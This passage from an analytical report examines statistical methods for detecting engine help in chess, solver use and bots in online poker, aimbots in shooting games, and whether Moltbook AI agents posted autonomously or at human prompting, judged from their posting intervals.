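| Difficulty *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality *q* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At move 3, the first product is *c*₂*q*₃ = 1 × 1 = 1, and at move 6 it is *c*₅*q*₆ = 1. All the other products are zero, so *A* = ½(1 + 1) = 1. On a graph with difficulty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, the game traces the same triangle twice, enclosing an area of ½ each time. A count of accurate moves would be two regardless of when in the game they were played.

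Turk and Polson tested the idea on simulated games. This area averaged −0.012 across 500 honest games and 0.214 across 500 games with moderate assistance. The standard deviation was about 0.40 in both groups, so the two distributions overlapped heavily. When they used all six areas to classify a single game, the AUC was 0.53 for the weakest assistance they tested and 0.71 for the strongest. A single game is therefore little use as evidence, and the method has to combine many games.

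### Adding up evidence over many games

Checking a player after every game increases the risk of flagging an honest player by accident, because each check can produce a false positive. If an official ran a separate test on each of 40 games, with a 1% false-positive rate per test, an honest player would have about a 33% chance of being flagged at least once.

Turk and Polson avoid this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an official can check at any time without raising the false-positive rate above a set limit. It starts at 1. After each game, the analyst compares the game's six areas with those of 800 honest reference games and calculates a p-value, the share of honest games that would look at least as unusual. A formula turns the p-value into a factor:

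*f*(*p*) = (1 − *p* + *p* ln *p*) / (*p*(ln *p*)²).

An ordinary game with *p* = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.64, and a surprising one with *p* = 0.01 gives 4.45. After each game, the analyst multiplies the running total by that game's factor.

The formula ensures that an honest player's factor averages no more than 1. The running total therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on one fair or unfavourable bet after another. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long the gambling continues. So if officials flag a player only when the total reaches 100, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged.

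Turk and Polson give a game-by-game record of one simulated player with heavy assistance:

| Game | p-value | Factor | Running evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 0.64 | 28.92 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.06 | 30.53 |
| 7 | 0.720 | 0.56 | 17.08 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.70 | 11.95 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
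| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |

Games 4 and 10 supply nearly all the evidence. The five fairly ordinary games between them reduce the total from 45 to less than 10, even though the player was receiving help throughout.

The factor of 17.75 appears twice because it is probably the maximum. Even if a game is more unusual than all 800 reference games, the analyst can't assign a p-value below 1/801, for which the formula gives 17.75. This is a useful safeguard because one extraordinary game can never produce a flag by itself. But the maximum also depends on the number of honest reference games. With 100 reference games, it would be about 4.5, and the total could not reach 100 without at least four extraordinary games.

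The 1% limit applies to each player separately. A site that monitored 10,000 honest players could still flag up to 100 of them, so Turk and Polson go too far when they write that the method needs no correction as the number of players grows. The limit also depends on the reference games fairly representing how the player now plays without an engine. Turk and Polson acknowledge that a player who has improved or changed openings may look unusual without having cheated.

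### How many assisted moves the test can catch

To find out how little cheating the test could detect, Turk and Polson simulated matches of 40 games, with 40 moves by the player in each. The cheat received engine-quality moves after the most difficult positions and played honestly otherwise. The table compares their results with the z-score that the 1/λ² argument would predict from simply counting how many of the same 1,600 moves agree with the engine's. The last column is this report's calculation, using match rates of 50% and 90%.

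| Assisted moves per game | Share of moves | Chance of a flag in 40 games | Expected z-score from a plain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | almost none | 4.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.15 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.79 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.00 | 16.0 |

The test is reliable only when the engine supplies at least about a third of the moves. Keren's simulated cheaters gained most of their advantage from one or two engine moves. A failure to flag someone is therefore very weak evidence of whether that person cheated, and Turk and Polson warn that treating it as evidence of innocence would be a serious misuse.

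A longer match may not help, either. In simulated honest play, the logarithm of the running total falls by about 0.3 per game on average, so evidence builds up only if assistance makes games unusual enough to reverse that decline. With the heaviest assistance in the main simulation, the logarithm rose by 0.313 per game. At that rate a flag is expected after about 15 games, and the simulated median was 14. With moderate assistance it rose by only 0.029 per game, so a flag is expected after about 158 games. With still weaker assistance the average change can be negative, and then the total tends towards zero however many games the analyst adds. By contrast, the z-score from a plain count keeps growing with the square root of the number of moves.

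The plain count does better in the table because the cheat is assumed to make no effort to hide the extra matches. Turk and Polson designed their detector for a cheat who tries to hide them. They compared two simulated cheats, a "uniform" one who gets a little help on every move and a "selective" one. They simulated the selective cheat by rearranging the quality of the moves in an honest game so that the best ones coincided with the hardest positions. This leaves the average centipawn loss, the number of engine matches and Regan's z-score unchanged. The table gives the AUC for one game.

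| Cheat | Match rate and average quality | Signed areas | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Selective | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

Each method is close to guessing against one of the cheats, but the combination works against both, so there is good reason to use the areas alongside Regan's model instead of replacing it. The 0.949 figure needs some caution. In another test in the same paper, where the selective cheat also appears to be a rearranged honest game, the AUC is only about 0.75, and the paper does not explain the difference.

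In simulations of strong honest players, the detector flagged 0.3% of 300 matches at Magnus Carlsen's level of accuracy. It flagged none of 400 runs modelled on Hikaru Nakamura, whom the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had publicly suspected after a long winning streak.

### The assumed delay

All of these results come from synthetic data. Turk and Polson did not simulate chess positions or analyse real games. They generated the difficulty of each position as a random series and calculated the quality of each move from a formula:

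*q*ₜ = (1 − θ)(−*c*ₜ) + θ(1.4*c*ₜ₋₁) + random noise.

The parameter θ sets the strength of the assistance. At θ = 0 the player is honest, and move quality falls when the current position is difficult. At θ = 1 the player is fully assisted, and move quality rises one move after a difficult position. The signed area measures this kind of delay. The simulation therefore shows that the detector can find a pattern its designers put into the data, but not that real cheats produce that pattern.

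There is a reason to doubt that they do. The value *c*ₜ describes the position in which the player has to choose move *t*. A cheat who asks an engine about that position will normally play its answer at once, as move *t*. To see what happens to the area in that case, suppose that quality rises with the difficulty of the current position, so that *q*ₜ = *bc*ₜ for some positive number *b*. Each term of the sum becomes

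*c*ₜ₋₁ × *bc*ₜ − *c*ₜ × *bc*ₜ₋₁ = 0.

The area is zero however strong the assistance is. In the six-move example, moving the accurate moves from 3 and 6 to 2 and 5, where the difficult positions are, reduces the area from 1 to 0 because the game now runs back and forth along a straight line on the graph. Adding a constant *a* to the quality of every move changes the sum only by *a*(*c*₁ − *c*ₙ)/2, which depends on the first and last positions and not on the help.

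This objection is the report's own. Turk and Polson use the same property, that accuracy responds to the current position, to explain why an honest player's area stays near zero. They do not apply it to a cheat whose accuracy responds just as promptly but in the opposite direction.

Their full detector might still catch such a cheat, because it includes five other areas. One of these, the area between difficulty and the running count of engine matches, is roughly the total difficulty of the positions where the player matched the engine, and it can rise when help arrives without delay. But it contributed little to the published simulation results, where almost all of the detector's success came from the delayed pattern. When Turk and Polson kept only the area between difficulty and quality, which captures that pattern, the AUC at moderate assistance fell only from 0.624 to 0.619.

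In some real cases of cheating, the help may come after the difficult position that prompted it. An accomplice's signal could arrive late, or a player might turn to the engine after getting into trouble and keep using it for several moves. Researchers could test for such a delay by comparing accuracy with difficulty at several delays, including none, in games where they know which moves had help. The 56 games from the tournament that von Hippel describes would be a small start, because the organizers chose when to send their suggestions.

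### Counting matches in the hard positions

The selective cheat may also be easier to catch than the AUC of 0.489 suggests. Turk and Polson conclude that no aggregate statistic can detect this cheat, but their proof covers only statistics that ignore which positions the matches occurred in. An analyst can instead give more weight to matches in difficult positions.

With a weight *w*ᵢ for each position, Regan's z-score becomes

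*z* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) / √(Σ*w*ᵢ²*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)),

where *m*ᵢ marks an actual match and *r*ᵢ is its predicted probability, as before. Equal weights give the ordinary score. A weight of 1 for difficult positions and 0 for the rest counts matches only where an honest player would seldom find the engine's move.

In a hypothetical example constructed for this report, each game has 40 moves, eight of them in difficult positions. An honest player matches the engine 20% of the time in the difficult positions and 57.5% of the time in the other 32, for an overall rate of 50%. A cheat consults the engine in four of the eight difficult positions and matches it 90% of the time there. Over ten games, the cheat is expected to make 28 more matches than the honest player.

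| What the analyst counts | Expected matches | Cheat's matches | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 moves | 200 | 228 | 2.9 |
| All 400 moves, after the cheat deliberately avoids 28 easy matches | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| The 80 difficult positions | 16 | 44 | 7.8 |

The cheat can bring the ordinary z-score down to zero, as in the rearranged games, by avoiding 28 matches in easier positions, but the count in the difficult positions stays at 44. Some of the avoided moves will also have been clearly the best available, so the cheat loses part of the advantage gained from the engine.

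Regan's model can already support a test like this. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan acknowledged the criticism that his method could miss players who cheat on only a few critical moves, and explained that his program can calculate an expected count and a standard deviation for any chosen set of moves. In *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* (2014), Goldowsky makes a similar point about school exams, where an exam board could look for cheats by checking a small sample of answers to questions it knows to be difficult, since cheats would do unusually well on them.

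This kind of test would need its own trials before anyone relied on it. The analyst would have to define a difficult position before looking at the player's moves, because otherwise it would be easy to pick the positions where the player happened to do well. The predictions for difficult positions would also have to be accurate. If honest players in the example found the engine's move 30% of the time instead of the predicted 20%, the cheat's z-score would fall from 7.8 to 4.9. An honest player judged against the 20% figure would have an expected z-score of 2.2.

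Counting only the difficult positions would not solve the problem of very rare help either. If the cheat in the example consulted the engine only once per game, a count of all moves would need about 300 games to reach an expected z-score of 4. A count of only the difficult positions would need about 42 games, which is most of a year's play for a professional.

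## Comparing poker play with solver strategies

A chess engine can usually find one best move because both players see the whole board. Poker players hide their cards, and the best strategy is often a mixture, such as betting 30% of the time and checking (passing without a bet) the other 70%. Either action is then consistent with the solver's strategy, so one hand proves little. Evidence of computer help has to come from how often a player takes each action over many similar hands.

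### What a solver computes

A poker solver is a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. For every hand a player might hold, the solver gives each action's probability and expected value. Poker players call equilibrium play "game-theory optimal" (GTO).

*Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) describes a poker game small enough to solve by hand. Two players each get one card from a deck of one ace and three kings. The first player puts in 1 chip and the second puts in 2. The first player then folds or bets 3 more chips. If the first player bets, the second folds or adds 2 chips to call. After a call, an ace wins the pot of 8 chips, and two kings split it.

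The second player could safely fold every king if the first bet only with the ace, and could profitably call with every king if the first bet with everything. In equilibrium, the first player bets with half of their kings and the second calls with three quarters of theirs.

To see why, let *q* be the share of kings with which the second player calls. A first player who bets a king meets the ace a third of the time and loses 3 chips. Otherwise the opponent also has a king, and the bet gains 1 chip after a call or 3 after a fold. The expected gain is

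−3/3 + (2/3)(*q* + 3(1 − *q*)) = 1 − 4*q*/3.

Folding gains the first player nothing further, and at *q* = 3/4 betting is also worth exactly zero, so the player loses nothing by mixing the two. The same holds in full-sized poker. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains that any actions an equilibrium mixes must have equal value, since otherwise the player would shift towards the better one.

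Mixed strategies make the poker counterpart of centipawn loss, the expected number of chips a decision gives up, much less useful. Against an equilibrium opponent, a player gives up nothing by betting every king, no kings or half of them, so only the betting frequency can show whether the player is following the solver's mixture. Someone who reads "bet 30%" and always bets will have the wrong frequency but will still avoid the actions that the solver rejects, so an analyst needs both measures.

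### How unaided players mix

Van Essen and Wooders had 34 experienced online players and 42 novices play up to 200 hands of this game against an opponent from their own group.

| | Bet with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Experienced players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Novices | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The experienced players as a group called much as a solver would, but their bets show that they were not using one. Individual players also varied more than chance would explain. Over the first 100 hands, a test at the 5% level rejected the equilibrium betting rate for 18 of the 34 experienced players, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. The other 16 passed without a solver's help, partly because the test had only about 37 hands per player in which they held a king in the first position. Matching a solver in one kind of situation is therefore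 weak evidence of using one, but matching it in dozens of different situations would be much harder to do unaided.

Wang and colleagues add that, in records of human play, players strongly favor a single action where the equilibrium strategy mixes several. But strong players now study solver strategies between sessions. An analyst who compares a suspect with players from 2013 may mistake the effects of that study for cheating.

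### From single hands to frequencies

The analyst first groups similar decisions, because exact combinations of cards, bets and chip counts seldom recur. A group might contain every hand in which the player acts last, nobody has bet and the pot is small. The solver's betting probabilities still vary within a group, so the analyst can add them up for the hands the player actually held to get an expected number of bets, as Regan does for chess moves. The poker site can do this for every hand, but opponents usually see a player's cards only at a showdown, so their records are much less complete.

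The analyst then compares the player's frequencies with the solver's and with those of strong unaided players. Suppose the solver bets 30% of the time in some group of situations and strong unaided players bet 40%. Each bet multiplies the odds that the player is following the solver by 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and each check multiplies them by 0.70/0.60 = 1.17. The table shows what happens if the player bets exactly 30% of the time.

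| Comparable decisions | Bets expected at 40% | Player's bets | z-score | Odds of solver use multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | −2.0 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 80 | 60 | −2.9 | 75 |
| 400 | 160 | 120 | −4.1 | 5,700 |

A test that flags only 1% of the 40% bettors and catches 90% of the 30% bettors needs

*n* = ((2.33 × √0.24 + 1.28 × √0.21) / 0.10)² ≈ 300 decisions.

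If the situation comes up once in 50 hands, seeing it 300 times takes 15,000 hands. A person who plays 500 hands a day would take a month to play that many, and a bot that plays 5,000 a day would take three days. Someone who consults the solver on only a few hands would have to play far more hands, for the same reason as in chess.

The table assumes that every strong player bets 40% of the time. If their frequencies vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a player at 30% is only two standard deviations from the average, however many hands the analyst collects. Adding new kinds of situation helps more than adding hands of the same kind, but a player's frequencies in different situations are not fully independent. Van Essen and Wooders found that players who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, so an unusually cautious player may bet too rarely in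 every kind of situation.

Bet sizes can add to the evidence. A solver works with a limited set of sizes, and a player who copies it may repeat them in spots where other players bet differently. However, poker sites offer preset bet buttons and honest players also learn solver sizes, which weakens this evidence.

An analyst can also compare a player's current play with their past play. *Game Playing Tactic as a Behavioral Biometric for Human Identification* describes software that builds a profile of each poker player's style, continuously compares current actions with it, and reports large deviations to the site. A deviation may mean that the player has started using a solver, or that a friend has borrowed the account.

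Play statistics are therefore only part of the evidence. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a project to detect poker bots that combined these statistics with network addresses, hardware fingerprints and records of clicking and timing. Early results were promising, but the project ended early because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work.

### Real-time assistance and bots

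Poker sites call it real-time assistance, or RTA, when a player consults a solver or strategy chart during a hand. The player still makes the clicks, so they are an assisted human, while a bot that plays alone is an autonomous agent. Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* bans both tools that play without human intervention and tools that read the current game and advise on it. The site can punish either without telling them apart, but it needs different evidence to detect each.

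In the peer-reviewed poker paper *Embedded Noninteractive Continuous Bot Detection*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2008) borrow a distinction between "human presence" and "human play". Human presence means that a person takes at least some part in the game, as an AI-assisted player does. Human play means that no bot is involved, which they thought was probably unrealistic to enforce.

Most of the warning signs they list concern the execution channel: known bot programs running on the computer, fixed reaction times, sessions of more than 12 hours without a break, and repeated clicks on exactly the same pixel. They proposed displaying each card as a distorted puzzle, so that a bot that misread its cards would play badly. After 15 minutes of practice, five volunteers identified 99% of the cards within a second. The experiment included no bots, and current image-recognition models could probably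 read many such cards. The puzzles also wouldn't stop a person from reading the cards and entering them into a solver.

Evidence of RTA can come from the company that runs the solver. Card Player, a poker magazine, reports that modern platforms log solver queries and compare them with hand records to distinguish help during play from review afterwards. This can be far stronger than frequency evidence. Wang and colleagues' data cover all 1,755 strategically distinct flops (the first three shared cards). Allowing for some flops being more common than others, a random query would match the player's flop about once in 1,400 times. The chance that two random queries would both match while the player was deciding is about one in two million.

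The analyst still has to count the queries that don't match a hand, because a player who made 1,000 unrelated queries while playing would have about a 50% chance of at least one match. The clocks used to timestamp queries and hands also have to agree to within seconds, since a query made just after the hand may be legitimate study. The log can't be used to detect someone who runs a solver on a private computer or reads a printed chart.

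The poker site GGPoker has used this approach. According to *GGPoker Partners with GTO Wizard to Crack Down on Poker Cheaters*, GGPoker banned 31 accounts after GTO Wizard, which makes a popular solver, helped identify suspicious solver use during live play.

GGPoker has since banned all third-party poker tools, effective December 1, 2026, according to Miller's *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (2026). The ban covers heads-up displays, which show statistics about opponents on the screen, but not programs that only arrange windows. USPoker's *GGPoker sets Dec. 1 for ban on PokerTracker 4, Hand2Note* (2026) adds that the site will scan for banned software and may suspend or ban players who ignore its warnings. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) describes the ban as a response to a scandal involving "superusers", cheats who can see their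 opponents' cards.

GGPoker's new Screen Guard feature also prevents screenshots, recordings and remote-viewing programs from capturing its tables. That should hinder bots and advisers that read the screen through software, but it cannot stop a person from typing the same cards into a phone. Miller mentions a system that flags unusually high win rates, which could indicate a superuser, a solver user, a bot or a very good player.

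Most poker sites keep their detection methods secret, as *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* notes, so outsiders can seldom tell how much weight a site gives each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Person consulting a solver | Bot playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | Near the solver's where the person looks up hands | Near the bot's own strategy throughout |
| Clicks and hours | Ordinary human patterns | Possibly repeated pixels, regular delays or very long sessions |
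| Device | A solver or overlay, or nothing if it is on a second device | Bot software or remote control |
| Solver company's log | Queries during live hands | Often nothing, if the bot has its own strategy |
| Other accounts | Usually no close match | Near-identical statistics if several accounts run the same bot |

### Bot rings

*The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) investigated the best-documented ring, Bot Farm Corporation, which mathematically talented students founded in Siberia. Chellel gave further details in a Bloomberg podcast, *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024). The group's program, "the brain", beat bots from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta in a computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013. The founders let partners run their own bot farms for a share of the winnings, and later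 sold the program to anyone who would pay. When poker sites improved their defences, the designers found ways around them. Some private poker clubs even invited bots in to keep their tables busy, so a correctly identified bot was not always breaking the rules.

A franchise like this uses one decision source for accounts with different owners, computers and addresses. Device links may not connect these accounts, but similarities in their play still can. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* describes a player who compared dozens of statistics for three opponents, such as how often they raised on the last card, and found that all the statistics were similar across the three. The accounts also played for hours without a break and spent more time playing than anyone else on the site. This comparison doesn't require a solver because it matches the accounts with one another.

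Long hours are a less dependable sign. *7 Ways to Detect Fraud on Black Friday & Cyber Monday 2022*, by the fraud-detection company SEON, describes leaked records in which all the suspicious sessions took place between nine and five. SEON infers that people were probably supervising the bots as a job. In an operation like that, people are present even though software chooses and makes the plays.

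Players still identify some suspected bots themselves. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) reports that a forum user spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bot accounts on the site WPT Global. The site eventually banned many of them and confiscated their funds. It paid the user about $3.85 per bot but did not refund the user's losses.

None of these enforcement reports gives an error rate, and neither do 888poker's figures for 2023, which Pilkington (2026) repeats in *Latest Gambling News*. The site closed 161 accounts for using bots and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers. The number of closed accounts doesn't show how many bots escaped detection or how many honest players lost their accounts.

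SBC News' *EvenBet Gaming reinforces hunt for AI threats in poker games* (2024) quotes the software company EvenBet as saying it can find potential bots with "up to 99% precision", but this figure can also be hard to interpret without knowing how common bots were in the test. Precision normally means the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and it falls when bots are rarer. A detector with 99% precision on a test set that is half bots would have only 50% precision on a site where 1% of accounts are bots.

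### Aim assistance in shooting games

Aimbots reverse the division of labour in RTA, because the player makes the decisions and the software aims. When the player also picks the target, the aimbot is close to a directed agent. The player's choices may look ordinary, so detectors examine how the aim moves.

*Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) describes two ways an aimbot finds its target. A memory-based aimbot attaches to the running game, reads data from it, calculates the required movement and injects that movement as if it came from the player's mouse. A visual aimbot uses an object-recognition model to find opponents in the same screen images the player sees. Anti-cheat software that checks the game's memory will miss a visual aimbot because it never touches that memory.

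Detectors can instead look for inhuman mouse movements, but an aimbot can imitate human ones. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with one such program, GAN-Aimbots. For the test data, 23 players played some matches without cheating, some with light aim assistance and the rest with strong assistance. Most common anti-cheat systems missed the program, but it became detectable when the assistance was strong. Cheaters can give up some of their advantage to lower the risk of detection, as they can with engine help in chess.

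*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) sets a trap for visual aimbots by placing decoys in the game to attract their aim. After the match, the method analyses a log of the player's position and aim at every tick, the game's smallest unit of time. It keeps only the ticks when the player was near a decoy and the line of aim crossed a marked area around it. It then groups neighbouring ticks into separate encounters, traces the path of the aim in each, identifies abnormal paths and combines them into a verdict on the player. Combining encounters matters because an honest player may sometimes sweep the aim across a decoy by chance. The trap depends on software moving the aim, so it would not catch a player who took tactical advice from an AI and aimed by hand.

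## What timing reveals about who is in control

The intervals between actions can provide evidence that the actions themselves do not. Chess sites, for example, time every move. An unaided player usually recaptures a piece within seconds but may think for minutes when several plans look plausible. Someone relaying an engine's moves has to enter the opponent's move, wait for the recommendation and copy it onto the board, which takes about as long for an obvious recapture as for a difficult sacrifice.

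### Move times in chess

The table gives hypothetical average times for four kinds of player in an online game.

| Who is playing | Easy moves | Hard moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided player | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Person relaying every move from an engine | 9 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Script with a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Script that waits longer when several moves are close in value | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |

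Move times distinguish the unaided player from the person relaying every move, but not that person from the simpler script, because both play an engine's moves without needing time to work them out. Even timing is therefore better evidence about the decision source than about the execution channel. The second script would pass as an unaided player, and so would a cheat who deliberately waits before hard moves.

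Regan's ratings of players at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship were far higher on quick moves than on slow ones, which fits the link between time and difficulty. But none of those players was known to be relaying an engine's moves, so the ratings can't be used to tell how much a cheat's move times would vary.

The people who judged games in Smerdon and von Hippel's survey did little better than chance, even though they could see thinking times. The cheats had received help only at critical moments, when an honest player would also stop to think. Suppose a player normally spends 35 seconds on each of eight hard positions, but takes 8 seconds longer on three of them to consult an engine. The average for the eight positions rises only to 38 seconds.

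Honest players can have even move times too. They play memorized openings quickly, and in a game with one minute per player they cannot think for long on any move. An analyst should therefore compare a suspect's move times with those from other games at the same time limit, ideally the suspect's own.

The main statistical tests for chess ignore the clock. In *Time and Difficulty*, Regan (2024) still lists only skill and engine values as inputs to his model. Turk and Polson describe a game as a stream that includes clock readings, but the "time" in their detector is only the move number divided by the length of the game. A player who took five seconds over every move would get the same score as one who made the same moves with long pauses.

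Lichess' two open-source cheat-detection tools, Irwin and Kaladin, both use move times as one of their inputs. The site stores these times to a tenth of a second, according to Lichess' *A better game clock history*. Irwin is a neural network. According to its project page, *irwin*, Stockfish first analyses a player's games, the network then assesses them, and the program retrains itself roughly every 24 hours to follow new trends. Kaladin, described in Lichess' *Kaladin*, runs neural networks on "insights", the statistics that the site compiles about each player. A contributor to the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?* wrote that Irwin looks for play typical of engines, while Kaladin looks for play that is unusual for the player.

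Neither project page gives a rule for move times, such as a minimum amount of variation. A neural network learns from examples how to combine timing with everything else, so a player with suspiciously even times might get a low score if the moves were poor. This makes it hard to tell how much timing contributed to any score. Neither page gives an error rate for timing alone.

### Agents that wake on a schedule

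On a social network, the intervals that help show who is in control can last hours instead of seconds. Moltbook is a discussion forum, launched in late January 2026, on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days, agents there appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. News coverage treated the posts as signs of emerging machine intelligence, but people could have told the agents to write any of them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let people post directly as any agent.

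Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by when they posted. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program whose scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes an agent at set intervals, which Li took to be four hours or more. The agent reads the site, posts or comments if its instructions lead it to, and then goes dormant until the next heartbeat. A person can also prompt the agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li therefore treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting.

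The coefficient of variation measures how regular a set of intervals is. It is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, so it is 0 when the intervals are all equal. Because it has no unit, we can use it to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day. The table shows two accounts that both post every four hours on average.

| Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
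|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 9, 0.5, 1.3, 9 | 4.0 | 4.58 | 1.15 |

For the second account, the squared distances from the mean add up to 83.98. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of intervals, gives 20.995, whose square root is 4.58. Dividing that by the mean of 4 gives 1.15.

Li first published results for ten days of activity and then extended them to fourteen days, with 226,938 posts. The extended analysis covers only the 9,838 accounts, out of 55,932, that had at least five posts. Li left out comments because agents often write them in reaction to something, whatever their schedule.

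| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li also looked up the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. In the original analysis, three of those accounts had coefficients above 1, including the founder of "Crustafarianism", a religion based on crustaceans. One was in the unclear range, and two had posted too little to classify. Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories. None of the six accounts looked autonomous, but the sample is small, and the conclusion depends on irregular timing being a reliable sign of human prompting.

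Li had no accounts whose true controllers were known, so the link between timing and control needed indirect support. The original analysis found that timing was associated with characteristics of the accounts' owners and the content of their posts. For example, 18.3% of the most regular accounts had owners with no Twitter followers, compared with 28.5% of the most irregular. These associations nearly vanished in the extended data, where Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both owners and content. Li therefore relied mainly on an accident in the site's history.

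### The shutdown as a test

On January 31, 2026, Moltbook went offline because of the exposed database. By the time it restarted on February 3, it had cancelled every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li interpreted this to mean that people who were actively prompting their agents noticed the restart and reconnected first, while agents left to run alone stayed offline longer.

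The 36.9% differs from the 54.8% in the table because the two figures come from different versions of the analysis. The 36.9% comes from the original ten days of data, in which Li classified every account with at least three posts and found that 2,877 of 7,807 had coefficients above 1. The 54.8% comes from fourteen days of data and a minimum of five posts. Early returners were 2.4 times as likely to be irregular as the accounts in the older analysis. Against 54.8%, the ratio would be 1.6, although a fair comparison would also require reclassifying the early returners by the newer rules.

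The shutdown itself caused a bigger problem by making regular accounts look irregular. An agent with 30 intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, has a coefficient of 1.36, so it counts as human-influenced even if nobody ever prompted it. The paper's start and end times for the shutdown are about 68 hours apart, though, and a gap of that length raises the coefficient to 1.90. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than one second.

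The gap left by the shutdown could account for much of the 87.7%. An account that posted before the shutdown and again within six hours of the restart has that gap in its record. The comparison group also includes accounts that posted only before or only after the shutdown, and their records have no such gap. Early returners could therefore look more irregular than average even if people prompted them no more often than other accounts. Li could test this by recalculating every coefficient without the interval that spans the shutdown.

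The need to log in again further complicates the test. No agent could return without its operator, so the order of return measures how quickly operators noticed the restart. An attentive operator might have been prompting the agent by hand, or might have reconnected an agent that then ran alone. The paper is also inconsistent about the order. Li writes elsewhere that heartbeat agents resumed posting before human operators did, and finds that the share of accounts with regular timing peaked at 47.9% after the restart.

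### Irregular posts without a person

Even without a shutdown, an autonomous agent can post irregularly, because many agents respond to outside events, such as a mention by another user. If those events arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the intervals follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The coefficient of variation is then 1, where Li's human-influenced range begins. If the events come in clusters, as mentions in a busy discussion do, the coefficient is higher.

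Short records add a lot of chance variation. The table shows how often an account with completely random timing would fall into each of Li's classes.

| Posts by the account | Looks autonomous | Unclear | Looks human-influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the original minimum | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| 5, the later minimum | 13% | 59% | 28% |

With only three posts, an account with no schedule has about a one-in-three chance of looking autonomous. This may partly explain why the autonomous share fell from 26.5% in the original analysis to 15.3% in the extended one. As the number of posts grows, the coefficient for accounts that post at random settles near 1, and the share of them that look human-influenced approaches half.

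A strict schedule does not guarantee regular posts either, because an agent can wake up on time and post nothing. Suppose that it posts at a fraction *p* of its heartbeats, chosen at random. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − *p*).

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a coefficient of 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them has 0.95. In the long run, only an agent that posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats will fall below Li's limit of 0.5. Li's autonomous class should therefore consist mainly of agents that post nearly every time they wake.

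How often the agents wake is also uncertain. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a default heartbeat of 30 minutes, not four hours, and quotes a Moltbook instruction telling agents to check the site once 30 minutes have passed. It also reports six changes to the site's instructions to agents over 40 days. If one such change moved an agent from 30 intervals of four hours to 30 intervals of half an hour, its coefficient of variation would be 0.78, even though it had kept to its schedule throughout.

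Timing can also make human writing look like the work of an autonomous agent. A person can write a week of posts in one sitting and have software publish them every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could time their prompts to imitate a heartbeat, but argues that this would limit their flexibility and might leave other evidence. An operator who wants to pass off human writing as an agent's could keep most of that flexibility by using a simple scheduling program.

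### What later studies found

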